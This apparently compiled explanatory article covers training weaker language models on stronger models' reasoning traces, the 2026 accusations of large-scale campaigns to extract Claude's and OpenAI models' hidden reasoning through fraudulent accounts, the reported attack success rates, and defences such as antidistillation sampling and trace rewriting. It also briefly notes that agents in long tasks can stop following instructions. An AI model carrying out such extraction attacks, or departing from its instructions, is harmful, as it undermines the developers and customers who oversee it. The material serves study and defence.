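# Training Weaker Language Models on Stronger Models' Reasoning: Data Access and Generalisation Beyond the Training Domain

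## How a model is trained on another model's reasoning

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most used to answer questions more or less immediately. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, first work through the problem in writing. They set up an approach, check it, and sometimes drop it and start over before answering. This written work is called a reasoning trace, or trace, and can run to thousands of tokens for a single problem.

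Building a reasoning model from scratch is expensive. A developer can instead improve a smaller or weaker model's reasoning by having a strong model write reasoning traces for a large set of questions, then training the weak model to reproduce them. The strong model is called the teacher and the weak one the student. Researchers call the method chain-of-thought distillation, hard distillation or sequence-level distillation, depending on their research area. The term "trace distillation" covers all of these.

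Critics object that the method requires access to a stronger model's reasoning, which many developers lack, and that the student improves only on the kind of problem it trained on. Whether these objections hold depends on what the student gets from the teacher, which in turn depends on the training procedure.

### From questions to training data

A developer begins with questions that have known answers. Competition mathematics is common because the answer is usually a number that a program can compare with the official one. Programming problems also work, since a program can run the code against test cases. The teacher attempts every question, often several times, choosing tokens with some randomness so that the attempts differ. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. A verifier, which is a program or another model, checks whether each rollout's final answer is correct. The developer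 discards the rollouts with wrong answers and trains the student on the rest.

In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) filter training examples by the teacher's final answer. For a question x with correct answer y, the teacher produces a trace r̂ and an answer ŷ, and the example enters the training set only if ŷ = y. Because this condition doesn't check the trace, it can admit flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck and exclude a sound argument with a slip in the last line.

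The filter also removes any question that the teacher never solves, so a better teacher supplies more examples, and harder ones. Kajitsuka and colleagues tested how much this matters on tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning puzzles. The students did worse when the training data included only examples that both a weaker and a stronger teacher had solved. Most of the stronger teacher's advantage came from the number of examples it supplied, more than from the quality of its reasoning.

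### The loss

The last step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training that raises the probability of given example texts, token by token. The student may be a base model, which has been through pretraining on general text and nothing else, or a model that already follows instructions. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, give the standard loss, which for one example is

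L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the question and y is the teacher's trace followed by its answer. p(yₜ | …) is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the question and everything the teacher wrote before it. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce L.

If a student gives three tokens in a trace probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01, their losses, using natural logarithms, are 0.11, 0.69 and 4.61. The unlikely token supplies 85% of the total of about 5.4. This share overstates the token's effect on the network a little. The derivative of −log p with respect to the network's raw score for the token is p − 1, so the derivatives for the three tokens have sizes 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99, and the unlikely token accounts for 62% of their sum. By either measure, when the student would have written most of a trace by itself, most of the training signal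 comes from the few tokens it would not have written.

The formula doesn't account for why a token was unlikely. The token may begin the decisive step of a proof, or it may be a verbal habit of the teacher's, unrelated to the mathematics. Yu and colleagues write that optimising this loss over long traces makes the model internalise "intrinsic causal structures" and so capture genuine problem-solving. That may happen, but the loss doesn't guarantee it, and their survey also lists experiments in which students seem to have learned mainly the format.

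During training, the student predicts each token from the teacher's earlier tokens, but at test time it has only its own, including any mistakes. This mismatch is usually called exposure bias. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) discuss it in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* and report that their student's outputs often differed from the training traces, for instance in length, and could drift into states that ended in wrong answers.

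### Copying text and copying probabilities

Distillation is older than reasoning models, and the student originally learned from the teacher's output probabilities, which gave it much more information than text alone. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) applied it to classifiers, networks that assign an input to one of a fixed set of categories. A classifier gives some probability to every category, and even the probabilities of the wrong categories are informative. For example, it is very unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but far more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. Hinton and colleagues trained the student to match all of the teacher's probabilities, which they called soft targets. With q for the teacher and p for the student, the loss is −Σₖ q(k | x) log p(k | x), summed over every category k. They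 also raised the temperature of both networks during training, which flattens the probabilities so that the small ones have more influence on training.

Hinton and colleagues trained a large network to classify handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on the test set. A small network made 146 errors when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets. The researchers then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. It still classified 86.8% of the 1,010 test 3s correctly, and 98.6% after they corrected its general tendency to underrate that category.

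The student generalised to 3s without any training examples of them, but it did have information about 3s. For each 2 and each 8, it received the teacher's estimate of how much the image resembled a 3. A student that receives only text gets the tokens the teacher wrote, without the probabilities the teacher gave to other tokens. The result therefore doesn't show that distillation in general will produce this kind of generalisation.

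Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, compared word-level and sequence-level distillation for machine translation. In the word-level version, the student matched the teacher's probabilities over the whole vocabulary at each position in the sentence. The sequence-level version aimed to match the teacher's probabilities over complete translations. This requires a sum over all possible translations, which is infeasible to compute because their number grows exponentially with length, so Kim and Rush used a single translation of each sentence instead. They trained a teacher, used beam search (which keeps several promising partial translations at once) to find its highest-scoring translation of each sentence in the training set, and trained the student on those translations as if a human had written them.

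The student trained on text did better than the word-level student from English to German, and about as well from Thai to English. It did so even though the text looks like a crude approximation of the teacher's distribution, since the chosen sentence accounted for only 1.3% of the teacher's probability in the German experiments and 2.3% in the Thai ones. Text is therefore not necessarily the poorer signal, at least for translation, where a student can learn much from a single good output.

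Trace distillation is the sequence-level method applied to reasoning traces instead of translations. Yan and colleagues derive its loss from the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student, which measures how far apart their probability distributions are over all possible responses to a question. They expand the divergence and drop the term that depends only on the teacher, since training the student cannot change it. This leaves −Σ q(y | x) log p(y | x), summed over every response y, where q is the teacher's distribution and p is the student's. Replacing the teacher's distribution with a single response ŷ that the teacher wrote reduces the sum to −log p(ŷ | x), which is the SFT loss. Current practice samples ŷ at random from the teacher instead of searching for the most likely response. When the pipeline includes a verifier, the student is trained to match only the part of the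 teacher's distribution that ends in correct answers.

Using SFT on sampled traces instead of matching the teacher's full probabilities can move the student further from the teacher. Suppose a trace contains a token to which the teacher assigned a low probability and the student already assigns a high one. Matching full probabilities would lower the student's probability towards the teacher's, but SFT raises it further because the token is in the training text.

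Developers accept that drawback mostly because they have to. Kajitsuka and colleagues note that companies with proprietary models often withhold the token probabilities, and that models from different families split text into tokens differently, so their probabilities cannot be compared directly. Training on the teacher's text avoids both problems. On-policy distillation, a newer variant in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token, again requires the teacher's probabilities.

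### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) uses a verifier and needs no teacher. The model writes its own answers, and training makes the good ones more likely. The best-known account is *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which presented the Chinese company DeepSeek's first widely used reasoning model.

DeepSeek's algorithm has the model write 16 rollouts for each question. In mathematics, a rollout gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise, plus a reward for showing its working in the required format. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are correct, each correct rollout scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training raises the probability of the tokens in correct rollouts and lowers it for those in wrong ones.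 DeepSeek left proofs out of the mathematics questions because their correctness is hard to check.

If all 16 attempts fail, they get the same reward for correctness, so none differs from the average and the model learns nothing about how to solve the question. RL in this form can only build on successes that the model sometimes reaches unaided. Trace distillation can train a student on a solution that it would never have found.

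| Method | Who writes the text | What the signal is | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace distillation | The teacher | The teacher's tokens | The teacher's text |
| Full-probability distillation | Varies | The teacher's probability for every possible token | Access to those probabilities, and matching tokens |
| RL with a verifier | The model in training | A score for each whole rollout | Checkable questions that the model sometimes solves |

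### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. The journal version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), appeared in *Nature* on 17 September. Most of the paper is about reinforcement learning (RL). An early version of the model was trained from a 671-billion-parameter base model using RL alone, which raised its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The paper also has a short appendix on distillation, which influenced later work by others at least as much as the RL research did.

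Researchers had been training small models on larger models' step-by-step solutions since at least 2023, but Yan and colleagues credit DeepSeek with showing how much reasoning ability the method could give a small model. They name fourteen open projects that later repeated or extended it.

The training set in *DeepSeek-R1* had 804,745 examples, or about 4.3 billion tokens. Mathematics made up 49% of the examples and code another 26%. Science and logic puzzles together made up under 3%, and the remaining 22% were general material such as writing, translation and factual questions. To make the reasoning portion, DeepSeek sampled several responses to each prompt and kept the correct ones. A program checked the responses where it could, and elsewhere another DeepSeek model compared them with the reference answer. DeepSeek also discarded traces that mixed languages or were hard to read.

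The appendix on distillation describes the examples as DeepSeek-R1's output, but according to the account of how DeepSeek made them, the reasoning traces came from a checkpoint after the first of two rounds of RL. DeepSeek also used the same set to train the final model. Strictly speaking, the students' teacher was therefore an earlier version of the model they are named after.

Once a strong teacher exists, generating traces from it is cheap. Creating the data took about 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000 at the rental price that DeepSeek assumed, compared with about 101,000 GPU-hours for the RL-only model.

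DeepSeek fine-tuned six students on the full set, making two or three passes through it. Four came from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and two from Meta's Llama family, with 8 and 70 billion. The two smallest Qwen models were already specialised in mathematics. DeepSeek did not apply RL to the students afterwards, although it expected that doing so would have helped.

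To test whether a small model could do as well without training on a stronger model's reasoning, DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by RL for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over repeated attempts. MATH-500 contains competition mathematics problems, GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and LiveCodeBench contains programming contest problems.

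| Model, as reported in 2025 | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, RL only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The distilled 32B model scored higher on every test, by almost 26 points on AIME. This is good evidence that a developer with a fixed small model and access to a strong teacher should start by training on the teacher's traces. It is weaker evidence about SFT versus RL in general, because the teacher owed its own ability to RL on a model about twenty times larger. The comparison is therefore between RL on a small model and distillation from a large model trained with RL, and it rests on one run of each. DeepSeek similarly concluded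 that distillation is economical, but that going beyond the present frontier may still require stronger base models and more RL.

The table is weaker evidence of generalisation than it seems. AIME 2024 is more recent than the students' mathematics training questions, which DeepSeek took from contests held before 2023, but its problems are of the same kind. GPQA Diamond tests science instead of mathematics, and the distilled 32B model beat the RL model there as well. However, the distilled model's training set contained about ten thousand science questions, and the RL model had trained on science too, so the subject was new to neither model.

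The smallest student's scores fit the second objection better. It beat GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, by a wide margin in mathematics but lost to it by about 16 points in both science and programming. However, one would expect the same pattern from any very small model that began as a mathematics specialist. DeepSeek did not compare the student's scores with those of the same model before distillation, so the table cannot separate the two explanations.

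These scores date from early 2025, and newer models have since passed them. In January 2026, Yan and colleagues reported that a distilled student with 4 billion parameters scored 88.5 on AIME 2024, higher than DeepSeek-R1 and all of DeepSeek's students. They used 448,000 examples and a different teacher, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and their student was a much stronger model before distillation.

### Four meanings of "generalise"

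People who argue about whether distilled students generalise often mean different things, because "generalisation" can refer to at least four separate abilities. In-domain problems are of the same kind as the training problems and out-of-domain problems are of another kind, but researchers set the boundary between kinds separately for each study.

A student may be able to solve harder problems in the subject it trained on. Researchers can test this by training it on school mathematics and then giving it olympiad questions. The facts and notation carry over, but the student has to combine more steps or find a less obvious one.

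Another ability is handling changed rules or wording. A student model trained to add in base ten can be tested on the same sums in base nine, or on a familiar word problem with different numbers and an irrelevant sentence added. These changes barely affect difficulty, so they test whether the student learned a procedure or habits tied to surface features of the training text.

Most people picture transfer as transfer to another subject, such as training on mathematics and testing on law, biology or reading comprehension. This is the hardest of the four to interpret, because such tests measure both reasoning and knowledge, and traces about algebra contain no biology. The choice of comparison also matters a great deal. In *When Does Reasoning Matter?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had one teacher answer the same 300,000 mathematics questions twice, once with a trace and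 once without, and trained students of five sizes on each version. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, students trained on traces outscored those trained on plain answers only at 7 billion parameters and up. On open-ended tests, they did so only at 14 billion, the largest size tried.

The last test is retention, which is whether the student can still do what it could do before. A student can fail this test and still pass the other three. When Boizard and colleagues gave students general training and then mathematical training, those above 3 billion parameters kept their general abilities, while those below 1.5 billion showed signs of forgetting.

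Distillation can also lower a student's scores within the training subject. Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated an earlier study's experiments, in which Qwen students had trained on traces for competition mathematics, and added the students' scores before distillation, which the earlier study had not measured. On five mathematics benchmarks, most of the students scored lower after distillation than before it. The students had already been through extensive instruction training, and those that went through fewer updates lost less, so Kajitsuka and colleagues suggest that distillation overwrote something better that the students had already learned.

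Results that seem to contradict each other may therefore measure different things. Yu and colleagues describe one study in which out-of-domain scores fell early in training and later recovered, and another in which they rose first and then fell. They suggest that the results may have differed because the studies used different test tasks.

### The objections in testable form

According to the objection about access, a developer without a stronger model's full traces cannot obtain the gains of trace distillation. Part of this can be checked against the public record of who can get such traces, from which models, and on what terms, since some companies hide their models' reasoning and others publish the models themselves. The rest can be tested by training copies of one student model on the same set of questions. One copy learns from full traces, and the others learn from what a developer could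 get without them, such as the teacher's final answers or the student's own verified attempts. If the copies perform about equally well, the objection fails even for developers who have no access. If the copy trained on full traces does much better, its lead measures how much developers lose without access.

One objection to trace distillation is that a student trained on traces from one domain improves on in-domain problems but not on out-of-domain ones. To test this fairly, researchers must define the boundary between the two beforehand and state which of the four abilities they are measuring. They must also score the same student before and after training, since comparing only distilled students can hide a decline in all of them. One solid out-of-domain gain is enough to refute this objection. A more cautious version is that trace distillation generalises less than RL does. Testing that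 requires training a second copy of the student by RL on the same questions, preferably to the same in-domain score, so that an out-of-domain difference does not merely reflect how much each copy learned.

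## Who can obtain a stronger model's reasoning, and what is lost without it

To train a student on a stronger model's reasoning traces, a developer needs a stronger model, traces it can read, and terms that allow training on them. It also needs questions with checkable answers, and enough money or computing power to sample solutions. Methods that match probabilities, such as on-policy distillation, also need the stronger model's probability for each token.

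A developer's access to these depends mostly on where its teacher comes from. The table compares a frontier laboratory, whose own models are among the strongest, with a company that pays to use such a laboratory's closed model and an academic group that downloads an open-weight teacher (one whose parameters are public).

| Requirement | Frontier laboratory | Company using a closed model | Academic group using an open-weight teacher |
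|---|---|---|---|
| A better teacher | Only for its smaller models | Yes | Yes, for most students |
| Readable traces | Yes, its own | Usually only summaries | Yes |
| Permission to train on them | Yes | Not for a competing model | Yes, under the common licences |
| Checkable questions | Yes, and it can pay for more | Depends on its field | Yes, in mathematics and programming |
| Affordable sampling | Yes | Pays per token | Depends on its access to GPUs |
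| Token probabilities | Yes | Rarely | Yes, but the student may split text differently |

### Finding a better teacher

A frontier laboratory cannot buy a better teacher for its strongest model, because nobody sells one, but it can use that model to teach its smaller ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes this as routine among frontier laboratories, which do it to make cheaper versions for their customers. The objection about access is therefore correct for the strongest models, but the limit there comes from the method itself, because somebody has to train the first strong teacher by other means, as DeepSeek did with RL.

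Most other developers can find a stronger teacher, and it doesn't have to be the best one available. Yan and colleagues used an open-weight teacher to train the small student that beat DeepSeek-R1 on AIME 2024. A narrow task may not require a stronger teacher at all. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained one model on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a recent open-weight model, and another on its own output. The two got the same score in financial reasoning. This is a single result from CTGT, a company that sells models for such uses, and later experiments test weaker teachers more thoroughly.

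### What closed models show and what their terms allow

OpenAI shows users of its closed models only a summary of the reasoning, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). The full traces are valuable for training because they contain information that the final answer leaves out. Google used to show the full traces of its Gemini models but stopped. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, thinks Google probably feared distillation (*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Interconnects). Some prominent early research on reasoning had used the Gemini traces before Google withdrew them, which shows that developers who rely on a closed teacher can lose access to its traces at any time.

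Even where a closed model's output is visible, its owner usually forbids customers to train competing models on it. OpenAI's revised usage policies, in force since 20 November 2026, go further. A customer who wants to build a replacement for OpenAI's models may not use them to write training data or exercises, grade or rank answers, or select data. The policies also forbid attempts to extract hidden reasoning, and they apply to people who do any of this on someone else's behalf. Customers may still build OpenAI's models into their own applications.

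OpenAI and some other developers offer business customers tools for distilling their models, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2026). The industry objects to what it calls adversarial distillation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, says this often means breaking a developer's terms of use or licence to train on its model's outputs. The association's main safety concern is that the student may acquire the teacher's abilities without its safeguards.

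These prohibitions predate the present dispute. Lambert recalls that academics and open-model developers in the United States worried about them a great deal in 2022 and 2023, but the worry faded later in 2024. The terms of service legally restricted smaller developers, but Lambert knew of no action against any of them.

### Open-weight teachers and their licences

An academic group avoids most of these problems by using an open-weight teacher, because it runs the model on its own machines and can see every token. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 under the MIT licence, and its release notes expressly allow users to distil it into other models. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models and OpenAI's gpt-oss models carry the Apache 2.0 licence. Neither licence restricts what users do with a model's output, so OpenAI allows users to distil gpt-oss even though it forbids them to distil its closed models.

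The model a student is built on also has a licence, which can be stricter than the teacher's. DeepSeek built two of its six students on Llama models, which Meta distributes under its own licence with additional conditions. A developer that plans to release a student has to satisfy both licences.

A group with the teacher's weights can also compute the token probabilities that commercial APIs (the interfaces programs use to send requests to a model) do not provide. These probabilities are easier to use when the teacher and student split text into the same tokens, as a large and a small Qwen3 model do.

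Suitable questions are easy to find in mathematics and programming, where anyone can download competition problems with known answers or test cases. In subjects where they are hard to find, developers often ask a model to write the questions or grade the answers, as DeepSeek did for responses that a program could not check. A company that uses a closed model for this has a second access problem, because OpenAI's policies cover both uses.

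The amount of computing needed for sampling varies widely. DeepSeek used about 5,000 GPU-hours to produce the training set for its student models. For Olmo 3, Lambert's team used millions of GPU-hours on the Frontier supercomputer, plus research credits for cloud computing, to produce synthetic data, meaning training text written by models. The gap is at least several hundredfold, although the hardware differed and not all of the Olmo 3 text consisted of reasoning traces. Lambert says the team could not have bought that much computing itself. Smaller groups can often avoid doing their own sampling, because several open projects have published the traces they collected from DeepSeek-R1 and similar teachers.

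Limited access to reasoning traces is therefore mostly not a problem for an academic group training a modest student model. It matters more for a developer who wants to match the best closed models, because the most useful traces for that purpose are hidden. Several companies have been accused of trying to obtain them anyway.

### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and MiniMax, of training on Claude's output without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so by its account the companies broke its regional rules as well as its terms of use.

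Much of the alleged traffic involved programming and using software tools. Anthropic also wrote that Moonshot later tried to obtain Claude's reasoning traces and that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for RL. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. Its post describes this evidence but does not include the records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution.

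In September, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies (2026). It names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. According to the agencies, the six extracted billions of tokens from American models over millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

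The advisory is a poor guide to which teacher model contributed to which student, because some of its details are wrong or ambiguous. It lists the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and its base model, V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, so neither can have contributed to the original R1, released that January. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 later in 2025, and the agencies may have combined several versions under one name. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released under a licence that allows distillation. These problems don't refute the advisory's general charge.

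The companies then published accounts of their own countermeasures. On 30 September, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI reported that it had stopped an effort, begun in early July, to obtain its models' protected reasoning. It attributed the core of the campaign to people connected with Moonshot. It counted 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on two days in July alone, a figure that covers attempts whether or not they succeeded. OpenAI said the operators had not broken its encryption or entered its databases.

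Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) estimates that new protections reduced the data harvested by distillers by about 90 to 99 percent, though it calls the evidence early. It also alleges that Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, distilled the cybersecurity abilities of leading American models.

OpenAI followed on 20 November with *Combatting adversarial distillation*. OpenAI reported that one class of attacks on its models' hidden reasoning had succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original defences, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For a second class, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and both the model and the defences changed between the two measurements.

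When DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI accused it of taking reasoning traces from OpenAI's models. In the supplementary material to its *Nature* paper, DeepSeek wrote that it had not intentionally included synthetic data from OpenAI in its base model's pretraining, although the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek also says that the reasoning examples used to train R1 came from an earlier DeepSeek checkpoint. Neither statement addresses Anthropic's later claims about Claude.

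The countermeasures also cause problems for legitimate customers. Anthropic acknowledged that some developers had to change their software and that it charges for requests its safeguards block, including the small share blocked by mistake. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to read them. In a long automated task, the trace is often the first sign that the model has stopped following instructions, so hiding it makes this harder for customers to notice.

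### How much distillation contributed

The agencies infer distillation's importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Lambert, responding in Interconnects to Anthropic's February post, doubts that volume is such strong evidence. Lambert thinks the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek were too few to noticeably affect its next model and were probably the work of a small team.

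The other two campaigns were much larger. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning set had about 20 billion, so that much data could make a real difference to a model. Anthropic's later figures suggest that demand was greater still. In *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, 许 writes that by October Anthropic had turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. Because Anthropic refused this traffic, and it may not have been usable training text, the total is a better measure of what distillers wanted than of what they got.

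Lambert mainly argues that training on many good outputs doesn't necessarily produce a good student. Researchers have often found that a particular teacher's text unexpectedly makes a student worse, and working out how to use that text is itself a research problem. The strongest models also depend on large-scale RL, in which the model must learn from text it writes itself, so another company's model can't supply that text. Lambert is convinced from the Chinese laboratories' published research that they are very good at RL, and doesn't consider distillation crucial to their success.

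But Lambert also describes cases where it helps a great deal. A laboratory without a training pipeline for some ability can improve quickly by using data from the model that is best at it. A company with money but too few chips can also get more computing power by paying for another company's API. In February Lambert thought Claude was an especially valuable teacher for agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks with software tools. He expected that advantage to shrink within months as other models caught up.

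Deciding between these views would require retraining one of the accused companies' models without the disputed data, which nobody outside those companies can do. The available experiments measure how much worse a student model performs when it gets something less than the teacher's exact traces. That question is narrower, but it matters more to most developers.

### Exact traces and summaries

OpenAI tested what hiding its models' reasoning traces achieves. It had a teacher model in the class of GPT-6 Astra carry out programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks, then trained two copies of the same starting model, one on the summaries that ordinary users see and the other on the exact traces. OpenAI gave both copies a small amount of RL and tested them on SEC-bench Pro, a security test, and ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in browser components and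 similar software.

The table gives the scores that 日本時事新聞 published, in percent, for the largest reasoning budget, about 520,000 tokens by OpenAI's weighted count.

| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before RL | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | After RL | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before RL | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After RL | 30.6 | 38.4 |

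The student trained on exact traces did better in every row. RL widened the gap from 6.4 to 9.8 points on ExploitBench but narrowed it from 11.8 to 7.8 on SEC-bench Pro, where the student trained on summaries scored near zero before RL and gained 29 points from it. A developer who gets only summaries may therefore recover a good part of the lost performance by running RL.

Exact traces were more useful than summaries only when the student had a large reasoning budget. With a budget of about 16,000 tokens, after RL, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench and the student trained on exact traces scored 13.6%. A likely explanation is that the second student had learned to reason at length and reached the token limit before finishing, but the scores alone don't establish that.

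OpenAI concluded that large numbers of a teacher's exact traces, even from permitted work, can teach skills that apply beyond that work. This bears only weakly on the objection about generalisation, because exploiting a weakness and defending against one are different tasks but require much of the same knowledge about software.

Anthropic made a similar comparison with Claude Opus 4.8 as the teacher, using SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real problems in existing software. According to 许, a student trained on full traces scored 80.4%, while one trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%.

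The published accounts of both companies' experiments omit the student's score before distillation, so they show the gap between the two students but not the share of the benefit lost by training on summaries instead of full traces. Summaries would provide about 89% of the benefit only if the student had started from zero. If it had started at 70%, summaries would have added 1.8 points and full traces 10.4, so summaries would have provided 17% of the gain. If it had started at 20%, they would have provided 86%.

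Both companies also have a commercial interest in showing that hidden reasoning is worth protecting. Their agreement is still informative because they used different teachers and tests. Both found that, with a large budget, exact traces gave the finished student an advantage of roughly 8 to 10 points.

Neither comparison includes a student that saw only final responses. Many developers have only these responses, which are not necessarily poor training data. A model's final response to a mathematics question often includes a worked solution, and the visible output of a programming agent includes the code it wrote and the commands it ran. In the matched comparison by Boizard and colleagues, smaller students trained on traces did no better outside mathematics than those trained on plain answers. How much a student loses by training only on responses probably depends on its size and on how much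 of the method the responses show.

### Traces altered to resist training

A company could also show its traces but change them so that other models learn less from them. The joint advisory similarly recommends that American companies subtly alter their responses when they suspect a distillation campaign. This is difficult because the traces must remain useful to honest customers.

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the probabilities from which the teacher samples each token, to favour tokens that would make a student worse if it trained on them. The company doesn't know which student a distiller will use, so it estimates the damage with its own small model, called the proxy.

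Let ℓ(θ) be the proxy's loss on some task, such as answering mathematics questions, where θ stands for its parameters. A higher loss means worse performance. If the proxy takes one small training step on a candidate token v, its loss changes by

Δ(v) = ℓ(θ + η ∇log p(v)) − ℓ(θ)

Here p(v) is the proxy's probability for v given the text so far, and η is the step size. A positive Δ(v) means learning to write v harms the proxy. Computing Δ(v) directly would require a separate training step and evaluation for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the trace, which is far too slow.

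For small steps there is a shortcut. Δ(v)/η approaches the inner product of two gradients, ∇ℓ(θ) and ∇log p(v). The same inner product describes how log p(v) changes when the parameters move in the direction that increases the loss. Writing g for ∇ℓ(θ), Savani and colleagues therefore estimate the harm as

Δ̂(v) = [log p(v; θ + εg) − log p(v; θ − εg)] / 2ε

The first term comes from a copy of the proxy made slightly worse at the task, and the second from a copy made slightly better. The tokens that are harmful to imitate are those to which the worse copy gives a higher probability than the better copy does. The company computes g once in advance. After that, one pass through each copy at each position gives the estimate for the whole vocabulary.

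With q for the teacher's probability, the teacher then samples v with probability proportional to

exp(log q(v)/τ + λ Δ̂(v))

The temperature τ controls the ordinary randomness of sampling, and λ controls how strongly the method favours harmful tokens. If λ is 1 and the teacher gives two words equal probability, but the estimated harm of one is higher by 1, the teacher will output that word about 2.7 times as often as the other. Words to which the teacher gives very low probability remain rare, so most of the trace should still make sense.

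Savani and colleagues used DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher, a smaller Qwen model as the proxy and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the student. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, the teacher scored 72% and a student trained on its ordinary traces scored 52%. Raising the temperature enough to lower the teacher's score by about 4 points left the student at roughly 52%. Antidistillation sampling, with the same drop in the teacher's score, lowered the student's score to as little as 40%. The harm carried over from a Qwen proxy to a Llama student, which matters because a company would rarely know which model a distiller is training.

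In another of their comparisons, raising the temperature brought the student below its score before distillation only after the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%. Antidistillation sampling had the same effect on the student while the teacher could still score 70%.

Later researchers found a larger loss of accuracy from the method than earlier work had. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) tested it with the same teacher, which lost 25.2 points on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 5.4 points on the harder MATH set. Accuracy scores also don't measure all of the damage. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes traces that reach the right answer but switch to another language partway through an English question, which a customer would probably consider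 a defect.

Ma and colleagues let the teacher write normally, then have a second model, gpt-oss-120b, rewrite the trace before the user sees it. They instruct the rewriter to keep the answer correct and the text coherent while making the trace less useful for training. To improve that instruction, another model proposes new versions, and the researchers score each one by how much accuracy small test student models lose. The table shows the results on GSM8K in percentage points.

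| Model | Accuracy with ordinary traces | Change with antidistillation sampling | Change with rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, Qwen 7B | 88.8 | −25.2 | +2.9 |
| Student, Llama 1B | 30.1 | −22.2 | −24.2 |
| Student, Llama 3B | 57.7 | −38.1 | −49.1 |
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 74.9 | −44.4 | −61.3 |

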